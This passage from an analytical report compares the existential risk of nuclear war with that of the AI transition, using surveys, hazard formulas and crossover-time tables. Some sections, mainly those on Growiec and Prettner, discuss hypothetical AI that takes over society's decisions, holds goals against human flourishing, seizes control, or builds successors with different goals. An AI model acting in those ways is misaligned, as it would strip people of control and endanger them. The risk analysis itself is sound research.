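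The news since the 2024 survey has mostly been bad. In 2025 India and Pakistan fought what Bunn describes as the first large-scale aerial combat between nuclear-armed states, with missile and drone strikes. Global Challenges Foundation's *GCF Risk report 2026* (2025) notes that the war in Ukraine has led some states to reconsider whether to get their own nuclear weapons. Zougla's *Σημαντική αύξηση στον αριθμό των πυρηνικών όπλων καταγφάφεται το 2025*, a Greek news report, mentions the expiry of New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian arsenals. It also reports that deployed warheads rose by 108 in a year to 4,012, although the world total fell slightly, to 12,187. According to IPS Noticias' *Potencias nucleares modernizan sus arsenales ante creciente tensión militar* (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute concludes that states are relying more on nuclear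 weapons as instruments of national power, reversing decades of effort to reduce their role.

The 2024 survey covered questions closely related to how much this should raise the yearly chance of war. The median expert thought a conflict between India and Pakistan with 500 military deaths would raise the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by about 40%, while the median superforecaster thought it would make no difference. If Russia and the United States fought on that scale, both groups would roughly triple their forecasts. Increases of this size are alarming for anyone living through them, but they are small compared with the uncertainty about what a nuclear war would do to humanity's long-term prospects.

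### From a detonation to a global famine

Most informed people don't expect the use of one nuclear weapon to lead automatically to an all-out exchange. Williams and colleagues asked how participants' forecasts would change if they knew that a state would deliberately detonate a nuclear weapon, other than as a test, before 2030. The median expert would quadruple their estimated chance of a catastrophe with over 10 million deaths, and the median superforecaster would multiply theirs by 6.7. Multiplying the groups' median forecasts of 5% and 1% by these factors gives about 20% and 7% (author's arithmetic, and rough, since it combines separate medians). In early 2024, forecasters on a public prediction site estimated that if at least one nuclear weapon killed someone in a war, there would be a 39% chance of more than 100 detonations and an 11% chance of more than 1,000.

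Even a very large nuclear exchange would not directly hit most of the world's population. The threat to everyone else comes from nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities rises into the upper atmosphere, blocks sunlight for years and causes harvests to fail. Scientists disagree about how bad this would be. According to the review *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), Xia and colleagues estimate over two billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan and over five billion from one between Russia and the United States. Reisner and colleagues expect such fires to produce less soot and spread it less widely, with milder effects.

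Estimates adapted from the work of Reisner's team and of an opposing group differ by a factor of about 68 in how much soot reaches the upper atmosphere per kiloton of explosive yield (author's own arithmetic). In the worst scenario modelled by Xia and colleagues, 150 million tonnes of soot would leave only 1,080 kilocalories of food per person per day in the second year, well below the roughly 1,900 that people need. That figure already assumes that survivors share food equally, waste none at home and eat the crops now grown for livestock. With 47 million tonnes of soot, the same measures would leave 2,380 kilocalories, enough for everyone.

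The worst scenario also involves about 4,400 detonations, more than all the warheads now deployed. But states could bring stored warheads back into service, and arsenals could grow again. Arsenals peaked at over 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, so a war then was presumably more likely to cause a global famine than one today.

### From famine to extinction or permanent collapse

There is almost no direct evidence about whether a nuclear famine could end humanity's prospects. The only nuclear attacks so far, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, used two small weapons against a state that had none of its own. A century without another attack would be some evidence about how often nuclear wars start, but not about their outcomes.

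The remaining approach is to reason about who might survive. Harvests would fail more in some places than in others. Xia and colleagues calculate that Australia's main food crops and fish catch would be larger in the second year of a nuclear winter than in a normal year, by 24% even in the worst scenario. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament pointed to New Zealand, Madagascar and the highlands of Papua New Guinea as places where enough people could live through it. In the very worst case, with too little food to keep everyone alive, equal sharing could be the most dangerous response because everyone would starve, while unequal sharing would leave survivors.

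ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins conclude that nuclear war appears unlikely to cause extinction directly, but would severely weaken humanity's ability to deal with other threats. Ord gives a similar reason for not rating the risk higher. He knows of no scientifically established way for an all-out war with present arsenals to cause extinction, and no solid account of how it would permanently end civilisation.

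The tournament still produced figures well above zero. Its superforecasters put the median chance of nuclear weapons causing extinction by 2100 at 0.074%, and its nuclear experts put it at 0.55%. "Extinction" here included a fall in world population to below 5,000. Dividing these figures by the same groups' forecasts for a war that kills at least a tenth of humanity suggests that about one such war in 54 would end in extinction for the superforecasters, and about one in 15 for the experts (author's own arithmetic, again from separate medians). It is hard to see what evidence could support the experts' figure. People who think in percentages may also find it unnatural to answer "one in a million", even when that is closer to what they believe.

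### What survival since 1945 can tell us

For natural risks, there is a much better way to limit λ. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that humans have existed for a very long time. They treat a yearly rate of natural extinction, μ, as unlikely if it makes humanity's actual record less than a tenth as probable as it would be with almost no risk. For a record of t years, this happens once the survival probability e^(−μt) falls below 0.1, so the limit is

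μ = 2.3/t

*Homo sapiens* has survived for 200,000 years, so the natural risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 per year. The genus *Homo* has survived for about two million years, which lowers the limit to 1 in 870,000. The method covers asteroids, volcanoes and natural hazards that nobody has thought of, as long as they are no more dangerous now than they were to our ancestors.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that no similar guarantee is possible for nuclear war. The nuclear age is too short for their formula to give a useful limit. With t = 81 years, the limit is about 1 in 35 per year (author's own arithmetic), and nobody thinks the existential risk from nuclear weapons is that high.

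A further objection to using the record at all is that humanity's survival is not evidence that the risk was small. If a nuclear war had killed everyone in 1962, nobody would be around to count the years. People who ask whether humanity has survived will always find that it has, whether the risk was large or tiny.

The objection applies much less to the chance of war than to the chance of extinction. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would leave billions of survivors who would know about it. Suppose that a fraction f of nuclear wars leave nobody alive. Among the worlds that still have observers after 81 years, the chance of having had no nuclear war is then e^(−81(1−f)h), where h is the yearly chance of war. The 81 years since 1945 therefore count as 81(1 − f) years of evidence, which is zero only if every nuclear war kills everyone. Even if f were one in 15, as the tournament's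 experts imply, they would count as about 76 years (author's own arithmetic).

For extinction itself, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply with models of how long a species takes to produce observers who can study their own past. Suppose this depends on a lucky step, such as the origin of language, which could come early or late. If the extinction rate were very high, most species would die out before taking the step. The few that took it would usually have done so early, and would look back on a short history. A long history is therefore still evidence of a low rate. In this model, allowing for the bias raises the upper limit on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two, however slowly observers tend to appear. The reply fails if observers need a long and fixed time to appear, because then every species with observers has a long history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible,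 since evolution and culture both involve a good deal of chance.

A version of their reply works for the nuclear age. People in 1955 could ask how risky nuclear weapons are as easily as people in 2026 can. If the yearly chance of extinction were high, most people who ever asked would do so in the early years, before extinction. Finding ourselves 81 years in is therefore some evidence that the chance is low. This argument treats us as if we could have been any of the people who ask, which philosophers dispute. The dispute makes very little practical difference, because someone who accepts the objection in full loses only an upper limit of 1 in 35 per year, and the surveys and models discussed here put the yearly chance of extinction hundreds of times lower.

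### A risk of six in a trillion

A calculation posted on the EA Forum in 2024 shows how low λ can go. It multiplies three numbers:

- a yearly chance of 1.31% that a state detonates a nuclear weapon as an act of war
- a 4.22% chance that the world then cannot produce enough food
- a one-in-a-million chance that this shortage causes human extinction

The product is 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 1.8 billion per year.

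The 1.31% comes from a crowd forecast of 29% by 2050. It is also close to the historical rate of one year with nuclear attacks out of 79. The 4.22% comes from a simulation that used crowd forecasts of the number of detonations and the share aimed at cities, along with the two rival estimates of soot. It counted food as insufficient if more than 84 million tonnes of soot reached the upper atmosphere. Both figures are open to question, but neither is extreme.

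This estimate differs from others almost entirely because of the one-in-a-million figure. Replacing it with the one in 54 implied by the tournament's superforecasters gives a product of about 1 in 98,000 per year (own calculation), which is almost exactly Ord's estimate of one in 1,000 per century. The superforecasters' figure assumes a war that kills a tenth of humanity rather than a global food shortage, but that difference doesn't explain a factor of nearly 20,000.

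The one-in-a-million figure comes from the lifespan of a typical mammal species, which is about a million years. This implies that its chance of extinction in an ordinary year is about one in a million. The calculation applies this rate to humans during a global famine because a starving humanity would be in roughly the same position as a typical mammal. A commenter objected that this uses the risk in ordinary years as the risk in a catastrophe. If both were one in a million, nuclear winter would add nothing to the danger. The analyst replied that humans with enough food are much safer than a typical mammal, which is fair, but that gives no reason to think a famine would raise the risk to exactly the mammal average. A climate scientist who had worked on nuclear winter guessed that 150 million tonnes of soot would carry an extinction risk of 0.001% to 0.01%, which is ten to a hundred times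 higher, though for a worse famine.

The analyst also estimated the chance that any war causes extinction by fitting statistical models to the death tolls of past wars, which gave 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ per year. Taking the geometric mean of this and the earlier estimate (the square root of their product) lowered the result to 5.9 × 10⁻¹², or about six in a trillion, per year. Past wars seem a poor guide here, because nuclear weapons were used in only one of them. An ordinary average of the two estimates would be 47 times higher (author's own arithmetic), and it is the right one for somebody who gives each model a 50% chance of being correct.

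Several readers thought that nobody could justify so much confidence about something so hard to model. The analyst answered that something complicated can still be extremely unlikely, and that for the superforecasters to be right, the calculation would have to miss 99.9998% of the risk. One reader didn't find that surprising, and gave the example of a program that is meant to print random digits but prints 200 zeros in a row. A bug is a far more likely explanation than chance. Similarly, when a model estimates a tiny risk, almost all of the real risk can come from the chance that the model is wrong. This seems to me a sound argument against the estimate of six in a trillion, but it doesn't provide a better one.

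### What an extinction estimate leaves out

One commenter on the calculation agreed that the direct risk of extinction is low and thought Ord's figure was too high. But the commenter argued that most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons is indirect. A war that destroyed Russia and the NATO countries would wreck international cooperation and might leave a dictatorship as the strongest remaining power, with a large influence on how advanced AI develops. States fighting for survival might also release biological weapons they would otherwise never use. Any of these could lead to extinction or permanent tyranny.

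Even a small chance that nuclear war leads to permanent tyranny would add more to λ than the calculated extinction risk of six in a trillion per year. If, for illustration, one in 1,000 nuclear wars with over 10 million deaths led to permanent tyranny, the superforecasters' 0.05% yearly chance of such a war would add 1 in 2 million per year to λ, more than 80,000 times the calculated extinction risk (author's arithmetic).

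The analyst doubted that such an outcome was likely, and would not have been surprised if the chance of nuclear war leading to a permanent regime through AI this century were below one in 100 million. But one in 100 million per century is still about 17 times the extinction figure (author's own arithmetic). The analyst also thought that civilisation would very probably recover from a collapse, and that a Russian first strike could destroy at most 3.4% of the world's urban area. These two points bear more on collapse than on tyranny, which could arise even if no cities outside the warring countries were destroyed.

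Some estimates try to include every kind of lasting damage. Aird's (2020) database of existential risk estimates includes one by David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after global catastrophes. He estimated that the expected loss of humanity's long-term potential from full-scale nuclear war is about 0.29% per year. To get this figure, he multiplied a yearly chance of war by the damage that researchers expected from one. Only seven of the 31 researchers he asked replied, including himself. Anders Sandberg's version of the same model gives 0.051%. Both figures include partial losses, so they are not values of λ. A war certain to destroy a tenth of humanity's potential counts the same as a one-in-ten chance of destroying all of it.

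### Crossover times

Aird's database also contains most of the estimates that do concern extinction or permanent collapse. Ord's estimate of one in 1,000 per century is a personal judgement, meant to indicate the right order of magnitude. Pamlin and Armstrong's 2015 figure covers both extinction and a collapse without recovery. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours gave a lower limit for a "civilization-ending" war. The highest estimate comes from *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which asked participants at an Oxford conference for their best guesses. The survey was informal and left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so Sandberg and Bostrom advise readers to treat the results with caution.

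The table shows how long each hazard, if it stayed constant, would take to match a one-off risk of 10% (calculated for this report using the crossover formula).

| Estimate | Event | Chance as stated | Per year | Crossover time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Extinction by 2100 | 1% | 1 in 9,200 | 960 years |
| Tournament nuclear experts | Extinction by 2100 | 0.55% | 1 in 14,000 | 1,500 years |
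| 80,000 Hours | Civilisation-ending war in the next century | At least 0.3% | At least 1 in 33,000 | At most 3,500 years |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 10,500 years |
| Tournament superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.074% | 1 in 105,000 | 11,100 years |
| Pamlin and Armstrong | Extinction or unrecovered collapse within 100 years | 0.005% | 1 in 2 million | 210,000 years |
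| Forum calculation, before averaging | Extinction | 1 in 1.8 billion per year | 1 in 1.8 billion | 190 million years |
| Forum calculation, after averaging | Extinction | 6 in a trillion per year | 1 in 170 billion | 18 billion years |

The longest crossover time is about 18 million times the shortest. It is also longer than the Earth will remain habitable, so on that estimate the cumulative risk of nuclear extinction never reaches the 10% risk from AI. The first five estimates lie within a factor of 12 of each other, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Aird warns, many of the people who make such estimates have seen each other's numbers.

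None of the hazards in the table comes close to 1 in 1,000 per year. Bunn uses that figure in one of his slides, but for the chance of nuclear war itself. Using the chance of war as λ makes the crossover times far too short. The 2024 experts' forecast of over 10 million deaths would give 41 years, and the 1.31% chance of any nuclear attack would give eight (author's own arithmetic). The calculation that uses 1.31% as its starting point, rather than as λ, gives 18 billion years.

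If natural risks are no higher than the limit of 1 in 870,000 per year, they would take at least 92,000 years to match a 10% one-off risk. Ord's estimate for nuclear war is nearly nine times that limit, and Sandberg and Bostrom's is about 95 times. Pamlin and Armstrong's is less than half the limit, but it could still be above or below the true natural risk because the limit is only an upper bound. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also cite a caution from the risk researcher Seth Baum that the limit ignores how natural hazards might interact with the weak points of modern civilisation. Early humans did not depend on power grids or on grain shipped across oceans, so their long survival is weaker evidence of how well we would cope if a large eruption cut off both.

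## Estimating the risk of the AI transition, and whether it happens only once

Few of the many published estimates of existential risk from AI estimate p, the chance of existential catastrophe given that the AI transition happens. Some give the chance that the transition happens by a certain year. Others, often called "p(doom)", give the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by a certain year. A p(doom) figure is roughly p multiplied by the chance of a transition by that year, so it can be low because AI seems safe or because the transition seems far off.

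The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, separate these possibilities. In their decision tree, AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans arrives within some period with probability p₁. It takes over society's main decisions with probability p₂, and its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start with probability p₃. If they don't, there is still a probability p₄ that the AI can't correct its goals when circumstances change, which they also count as fatal. The chance of an AI catastrophe within the period is then

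p₁ × p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃)p₄]

Dividing this by p₁ leaves p. The table does so for three of their scenarios (the last column is the author's own arithmetic).

| Scenario | Chance of transition, p₁ | Chance of AI catastrophe | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Radically Agnostic" | 50% | 19% | 38% |
| "Machines of Loving Grace" | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| "Nothing Ever Changes" | 20% | 0.38% | 1.9% |

Two people could agree that the chance of catastrophe is about 20% and still disagree by a factor of two about how dangerous the transition is. Growiec and Prettner chose their four inputs to match well-known people's overall estimates, and they warn against attributing the inputs to those people. Growiec and Prettner know of no survey that has asked experts for each input separately.

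Dividing any estimate of AI risk by 2100 by the chance of a transition by then gives p in the same way. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. Then p is 20% if the forecaster thinks a transition by 2100 is 50% likely, and about 11% if they think it is 90% likely. With Ord's estimate of the nuclear hazard, 1 in 100,000 per year, the crossover time is about 22,300 years in the first case and 11,800 in the second (author's own arithmetic). The division assumes that any catastrophe would follow soon after the transition. If it could take decades, some catastrophes caused by a transition before 2100 would happen after 2100, and the calculation would underestimate p.

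According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Growiec and Prettner list his estimate of the probability of doom as about 50%. These figures needn't conflict, because a longer period leaves more time for the transition to happen, and Growiec and Prettner's definition of doom includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

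Some forecasters may also give low figures because they expect governments to ban or restrict AI, as a reader of Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* suspected. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. A permanent ban would lower p₁, but it wouldn't make the transition any safer if somebody later broke the ban.

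### What experts and forecasters estimate

Ord estimated in 2020 that "unaligned artificial intelligence" has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within 100 years. He says that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. For AI, that gives a range of about 3% to 30% and puts the crossover with his nuclear hazard between 3,400 and 35,700 years away (author's own arithmetic). *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum post, questions whether a factor of three is wide enough and notes that Ord doesn't define "unaligned AI". He concentrates on an AI system seizing control but also mentions deliberate misuse and a "slow slide into an AI-controlled future", and it is unclear whether the 10% includes them. The scope matters because a slow slide is much less like a one-off risk than a seizure of control is.

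Aird's database includes two other estimates from 2020 that are even further apart, at 50% and 0.05%. However, the lower one covers only a single route to catastrophe, and its author said not to take it very seriously.

The largest recent survey is by the research group AI Impacts, which questioned AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It repeated a question from the group's 2023 survey, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), that asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. In 2023, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. In 2024, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

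The question has no end date, which makes the answers more useful here than a figure for 2100. Researchers who think the transition is bound to happen eventually should give an answer close to p. However, their answers would also include any harm AI might do long afterwards, so the survey can't show how much of the risk is one-off.

The researchers also disagreed widely. Hanania gives the quartiles of their answers as 1%, 10% and 25%, so half of them answered below 1% or above 25%. With Ord's nuclear hazard, the crossover comes after about 1,000 years if p is 1% and 28,800 years if p is 25% (author's own arithmetic).

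The sample has weaknesses too. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at leading AI venues in 2023. Only 2,052 responded, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. Portfolio notes that the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined an earlier round because many questions took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". If other sceptics did the same, the average risk estimate will be too high.

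Self-selection can have a very large effect. People attending a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to an adapted version of the question, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023.

Forecasters on Metaculus give lower estimates. Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026 the forecasters' mean estimate for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5%, of which AI contributed about three percentage points. These forecasters have little incentive to predict extinction, since they would receive no points if it happened. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed experts and forecasters about AI in late spring 2026, but according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* report, it asked about a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Most of humanity could survive such a catastrophe, so the answers would overstate p, just as the chance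 of nuclear war overstates λ.

The value of p remains uncertain. Ten percent is a reasonable illustration because it matches both Ord's estimate and the researchers' median, but many well-informed people would put p ten times lower or several times higher.

### How much state risk builds up before the transition

Forecast dates for the AI transition have moved closer. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2061. In the December 2024 survey, the date was 2042. But researchers in the same survey gave 2098 as the date when machines would be able to take over every occupation. The surveyors couldn't fully explain the 56-year gap. Growiec and Prettner collect other forecasts between 2027 and 2047, including a Metaculus median of 2032.

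These differences have little effect on the state risk before the transition. Ord's nuclear hazard would add up to about 0.016% between 2026 and 2042, and 0.07% by 2098. Even the highest estimate from the last section, Sandberg and Bostrom's 1 in 9,200 per year, would reach 0.17% by 2042 and 0.8% by 2098 (this report's calculation). All of these are far below a p of 10%. The date has a much larger effect on how much safety work people can finish before the transition.

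### Why a one-off risk has no constant yearly rate

Aird's database converts Ord's total existential risk of about 17% over the next century into 0.19% per year. The conversion is useful for comparing his estimate with others that cover 80 or 500 years. But readers can easily mistake the annual figure for a hazard rate that will continue, which leads to very misleading answers.

Unaligned AI accounts for about 10 of the 17 percentage points in Ord's risk estimate. A 17% risk in every century would give a total risk of 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or 84%, over a thousand years, but this calculation counts the AI transition ten times.

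The table shows how the total risk over 1,000 years depends on which risks recur after the first century. The figures are this report's own calculations, based on Ord's estimates and assuming the risks are independent.

| Risks that recur every century | Total risk over 1,000 years |
|---|---|
| All of them | 84% |
| All except AI | 60% |
| Only nuclear war, environmental damage and natural hazards | 19% |

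Each row starts with a 17% risk in the first century. Much of the gap between the last two rows comes from engineered pandemics and from man-made risks that Ord groups as "unforeseen" or "other". Any of these risks might be temporary or lasting, and his estimates for a single century don't show which.

Annualising the risk also makes the near future look too safe. A 10% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.1% per year, or 1% over a decade. But if the transition happens in 2032, the whole 10% falls within the next ten years.

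A yearly figure makes sense when the date of the transition is uncertain, as long as the figure falls over time. Suppose the transition arrives at a constant rate μ and causes a catastrophe with probability p. Leaving other risks aside, the average chance of an AI catastrophe t years from now is then about μp·e^(−μt) per year. With μ at 5% and p at 10%, this starts at 0.5% per year and falls to 0.003% after a century, because by then the transition has almost certainly already happened. The yearly chances never add up to more than 10%, however long the period (author's own arithmetic).

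### Gradual damage from AI

All of this assumes that the danger ends with the transition. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) uses the term "decisive" for the familiar hypothesis that a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe. She contrasts it with an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

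Her example is set in 2040. AI has spread so much false content that people can no longer agree on basic facts, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Criminals can break into ordinary household devices, and governments watch everyone. None of these problems could end civilisation on its own. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents, markets crash, governments are too distrustful and preoccupied to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

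Kasirzadeh gives no hazard function, but a simple one would be

λ_A(t) = q × f(t)

where λ_A is the yearly existential hazard from AI after the transition, q is the yearly chance of a severe shock, and f(t) is the chance that such a shock causes permanent collapse. Decisive risk is a single spike of size p. In the accumulative case, q might never change while f rises as society becomes more fragile.

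She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its prospects for good. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread further than in the past. But the survivors might still rebuild, as they might after a nuclear war, so f could be very small even in a badly weakened society.

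### A constant risk while AI runs

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long people should use AI that makes them richer but might kill them all. In his simplest model, consumption per person grows at a rate g while the AI runs, and the yearly chance of extinction is δ, so the chance of surviving T years of use is e^(−δT).

Another year of AI brings a gain of g in consumption and a chance δ of losing everything. Jones measures what people would lose by v, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. It is worth continuing as long as δv is less than g, so people should stop when

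v = g/δ

In the United States today, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is about 6. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra money is worth less to them.

Suppose g is 10% and δ is 1%, so g/δ is 10. Jones first uses logarithmic utility, a common assumption under which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. In that case, v reaches 10 when consumption has grown 55-fold. This takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. If people are more risk-averse, so that even infinite wealth could bring only limited wellbeing, they should stop much sooner. In one such case, they run the AI for 4.5 years and accept a 4% risk. If δ is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is already below 6, and they should not run the AI at all. Jones describes both values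 of δ as "completely made up".

Jones's formula for survival is the same as the one for nuclear war, but people can end the AI risk by switching off the AI. They then keep their new wealth and face no further danger. Jones also simplifies the model so that all the growth and all the risk happen at once. People then face a one-off risk of 1 − e^(−δT), whose size they choose, so Growiec and Prettner classify his model as one of one-off risk.

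The result depends heavily on the assumption that people can stop using AI and keep the gains. An economy that had grown 55-fold by using AI might be unable to function without it. If people had to keep running the AI, a δ of 1% a year would give a total risk of 63% after a century and over 99.99% after a millennium (author's own arithmetic).

Misuse is probably the part of AI risk that a constant δ describes best. In the lecture slides *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) treats misuse as a separate kind of existential risk and gives the example of someone using AI to design an extremely lethal virus whose symptoms take three weeks to appear. That danger lasts as long as people have access to AI systems that can do this, even if the systems never try to seize control.

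### A risk that grows with the economy

Growiec and Prettner allow for catastrophe long after an AI takeover that seems to go well. In one of their cases, an AI values only some of the things that people need to survive. People are safe until somebody invents a technology that lets the AI provide the things it values without the rest, and then people die. This is a one-off risk with a delay, so a forecast that stops at 2100 would leave it out if the technology came in 2150.

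In another case, the side effects of growth gradually make the world more dangerous. These could include pollution, weapons that might start a global war, or people's loss of control over their own lives. Growiec and Prettner let the hazard rise with the logarithm of consumption. If consumption starts at 1 and grows at a rate g, the hazard after t years is

m(t) = εgt

where ε measures how strongly consumption raises the danger. Adding up this hazard over time gives a survival probability of e^(−εgt²/2). The accumulated hazard grows with the square of time, so doubling the horizon quadruples it. Extinction is eventually certain, and humanity's expected lifespan after the takeover is

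√(π/(2εg))

Growing four times as fast therefore halves the expected lifespan.

The table compares these models with a one-off risk, using the author's own arithmetic and illustrative values. In Jones's model, δ is 1% and people never switch off the AI. In the mounting-risk model, ε is 0.00001 and g is 30%. In the gradual-damage model, a severe shock has a 2% chance of happening each year, and the chance that a shock causes permanent collapse rises steadily from zero to 5% over a century, then stays there.

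| Model of AI risk | 10 years after the transition | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off risk of 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Constant hazard (Jones) | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.99% |
| Mounting hazard (Growiec and Prettner) | 0.015% | 1.5% | 78% |
| Gradual damage (after Kasirzadeh) | 0.05% | 4.9% | 61% |

The mounting hazard and the gradual damage both look harmless for the first decade, so a society facing either could easily conclude that its AI transition had succeeded when nearly all of the risk was still to come.

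The 78% isn't realistic, though, because an economy growing at 30% per year for a thousand years would become about 10¹³⁰ times larger, which is physically impossible. Growiec and Prettner's alternative formula, in which the hazard rises with consumption but levels off at a maximum of m̄, is more plausible over long periods. Once the hazard has levelled off, it is an ordinary state risk.

They calculate the highest m̄ that a planner acting in everyone's interest would accept in return for faster growth. With 30% growth, a 3% discount rate and fairly high risk aversion, it is about 1 in 11,400 per year. With logarithmic utility, it is 1.7% per year, nearly 190 times higher. As in Jones's model, the answer depends more on how much people value extra wealth than on how fast AI makes the economy grow. The planner with fairly high risk aversion would also accept an immediate one-off extinction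 risk of only about 0.28%. (The paper's text once gives this as 0.0028%, but its table has 0.0028 as a probability.)

Growiec and Prettner's rising hazard applies to a world in which the AI locked in its goals before anyone understood the side effects. They expect an AI that could correct its own goals to notice the growing danger and spend more on safety, so a rising hazard isn't inevitable.

### More than one transition

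The AI transition might also happen several times. Growiec and Prettner point out that an AI with good goals might replace itself with a more powerful successor whose goals are different. If humanity goes through n transitions, each with an independent risk of p, its chance of surviving all of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 10%, the chance of surviving five transitions is 59%, and the chance of surviving ten is 35% (author's own arithmetic). If a new transition came every 50 years for as long as civilisation lasted, the long-run effect would be the same as a constant hazard of about 1 in 475 per year. That is far higher than any of the nuclear war estimates in the previous section.

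The formula assumes that people, or the AI systems helping them, learn nothing between transitions. If the first transition carried a 10% risk and each later one carried half the risk of the one before, the total risk from an endless series would be only about 19% (author's own arithmetic). Long-run risk therefore depends more on whether the risk of later transitions falls quickly enough than on how many there are.

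### The total when AI adds a yearly hazard

If AI leaves behind a constant yearly hazard λ_A after a transition at the start of the period, the survival formula becomes

S(T) = (1 − p)e^(−(λ + λ_A)T)

Suppose that AI's total risk over the first century is 10%, but people disagree about how much of it recurs. The table divides that risk between a one-off part, p, and a yearly part, λ_A, and adds Ord's nuclear hazard of 1 in 100,000 per year (author's own arithmetic).

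| Share of the first century's AI risk that recurs | Total risk, 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1% | 10.9% | 18.6% |
| One tenth | 10.1% | 19.0% | 71.3% |
| Half | 10.1% | 44.5% | 99.6% |
| All | 10.1% | 65.5% | 99.998% |

A survey about only the next hundred years couldn't distinguish between these rows, but over 10,000 years they range from probable survival to almost certain catastrophe.

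In the row where a tenth recurs, λ_A is about 1 in 9,500 per year, more than ten times Ord's nuclear hazard. AI is then both the larger one-off risk and the larger yearly risk, and nuclear war never catches up with it. In general, the crossover time becomes

T = −ln(1 − p)/(λ − λ_A)

and there is no crossover at all unless λ is greater than λ_A. Even when it is, a smaller hazard from AI can delay the crossover considerably. With p at 10% and a nuclear hazard of 1 in 10,000 per year, an AI hazard half that size doubles the crossover time from about 1,050 years to about 2,100.

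## What each risk does to the other

The calculations so far have mostly kept the nuclear hazard unchanged after the AI transition. That is a strange assumption, because AI capable of ending civilisation would very probably change the chance of nuclear war, for better or worse. A nuclear war could also change when people build such AI, how carefully they build it and who controls it.

To include AI's effect on the hazard, suppose that the transition happens at the start of the period and has three possible outcomes:

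- an existential catastrophe, with probability p
- existential security, with probability s, meaning that the yearly hazard falls close to zero and stays there
- survival with the old hazard λ, with the remaining probability, 1 − p − s

If the hazard under security is exactly zero, a secure world survives to any date. A world with the old hazard survives T years with probability e^(−λT). The chance that humanity survives T years is therefore

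S(T) = s + (1 − p − s)e^(−λT)

As T grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and S(T) falls towards s. The table shows the author's own calculations for the illustrative values p = 10%, s = 50% and λ = 1 in 10,000 per year.

| Horizon | Lost to AI | Lost to nuclear war afterwards | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 10% | 0.4% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 years | 10% | 3.8% | 13.8% |
| 10,000 years | 10% | 25.3% | 35.3% |
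| No limit | 10% | 40% | 50% |

Nuclear war overtakes AI as a cause of catastrophe after

T = −ln(1 − p/(1 − p − s))/λ

which is about 2,900 years here. With no chance of security, it would be about 1,200.

Nuclear war can end at most 1 − p − s of all worlds, because the rest are already lost or secure. It can overtake AI only if 1 − p − s is greater than p, however long the horizon. If p is 10%, s has to be below 80%. If p is above 50%, nuclear war can't overtake AI even when s is zero.

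*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post, describes how economists usually discount the future at a fixed yearly rate to allow for the chance that everyone will be dead. The Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, used 0.1% per year, which implies a chance of less than 1 in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. A fixed rate assumes that s is zero. If s were 50%, the chance of surviving that long would be at least 50%, however high λ was.

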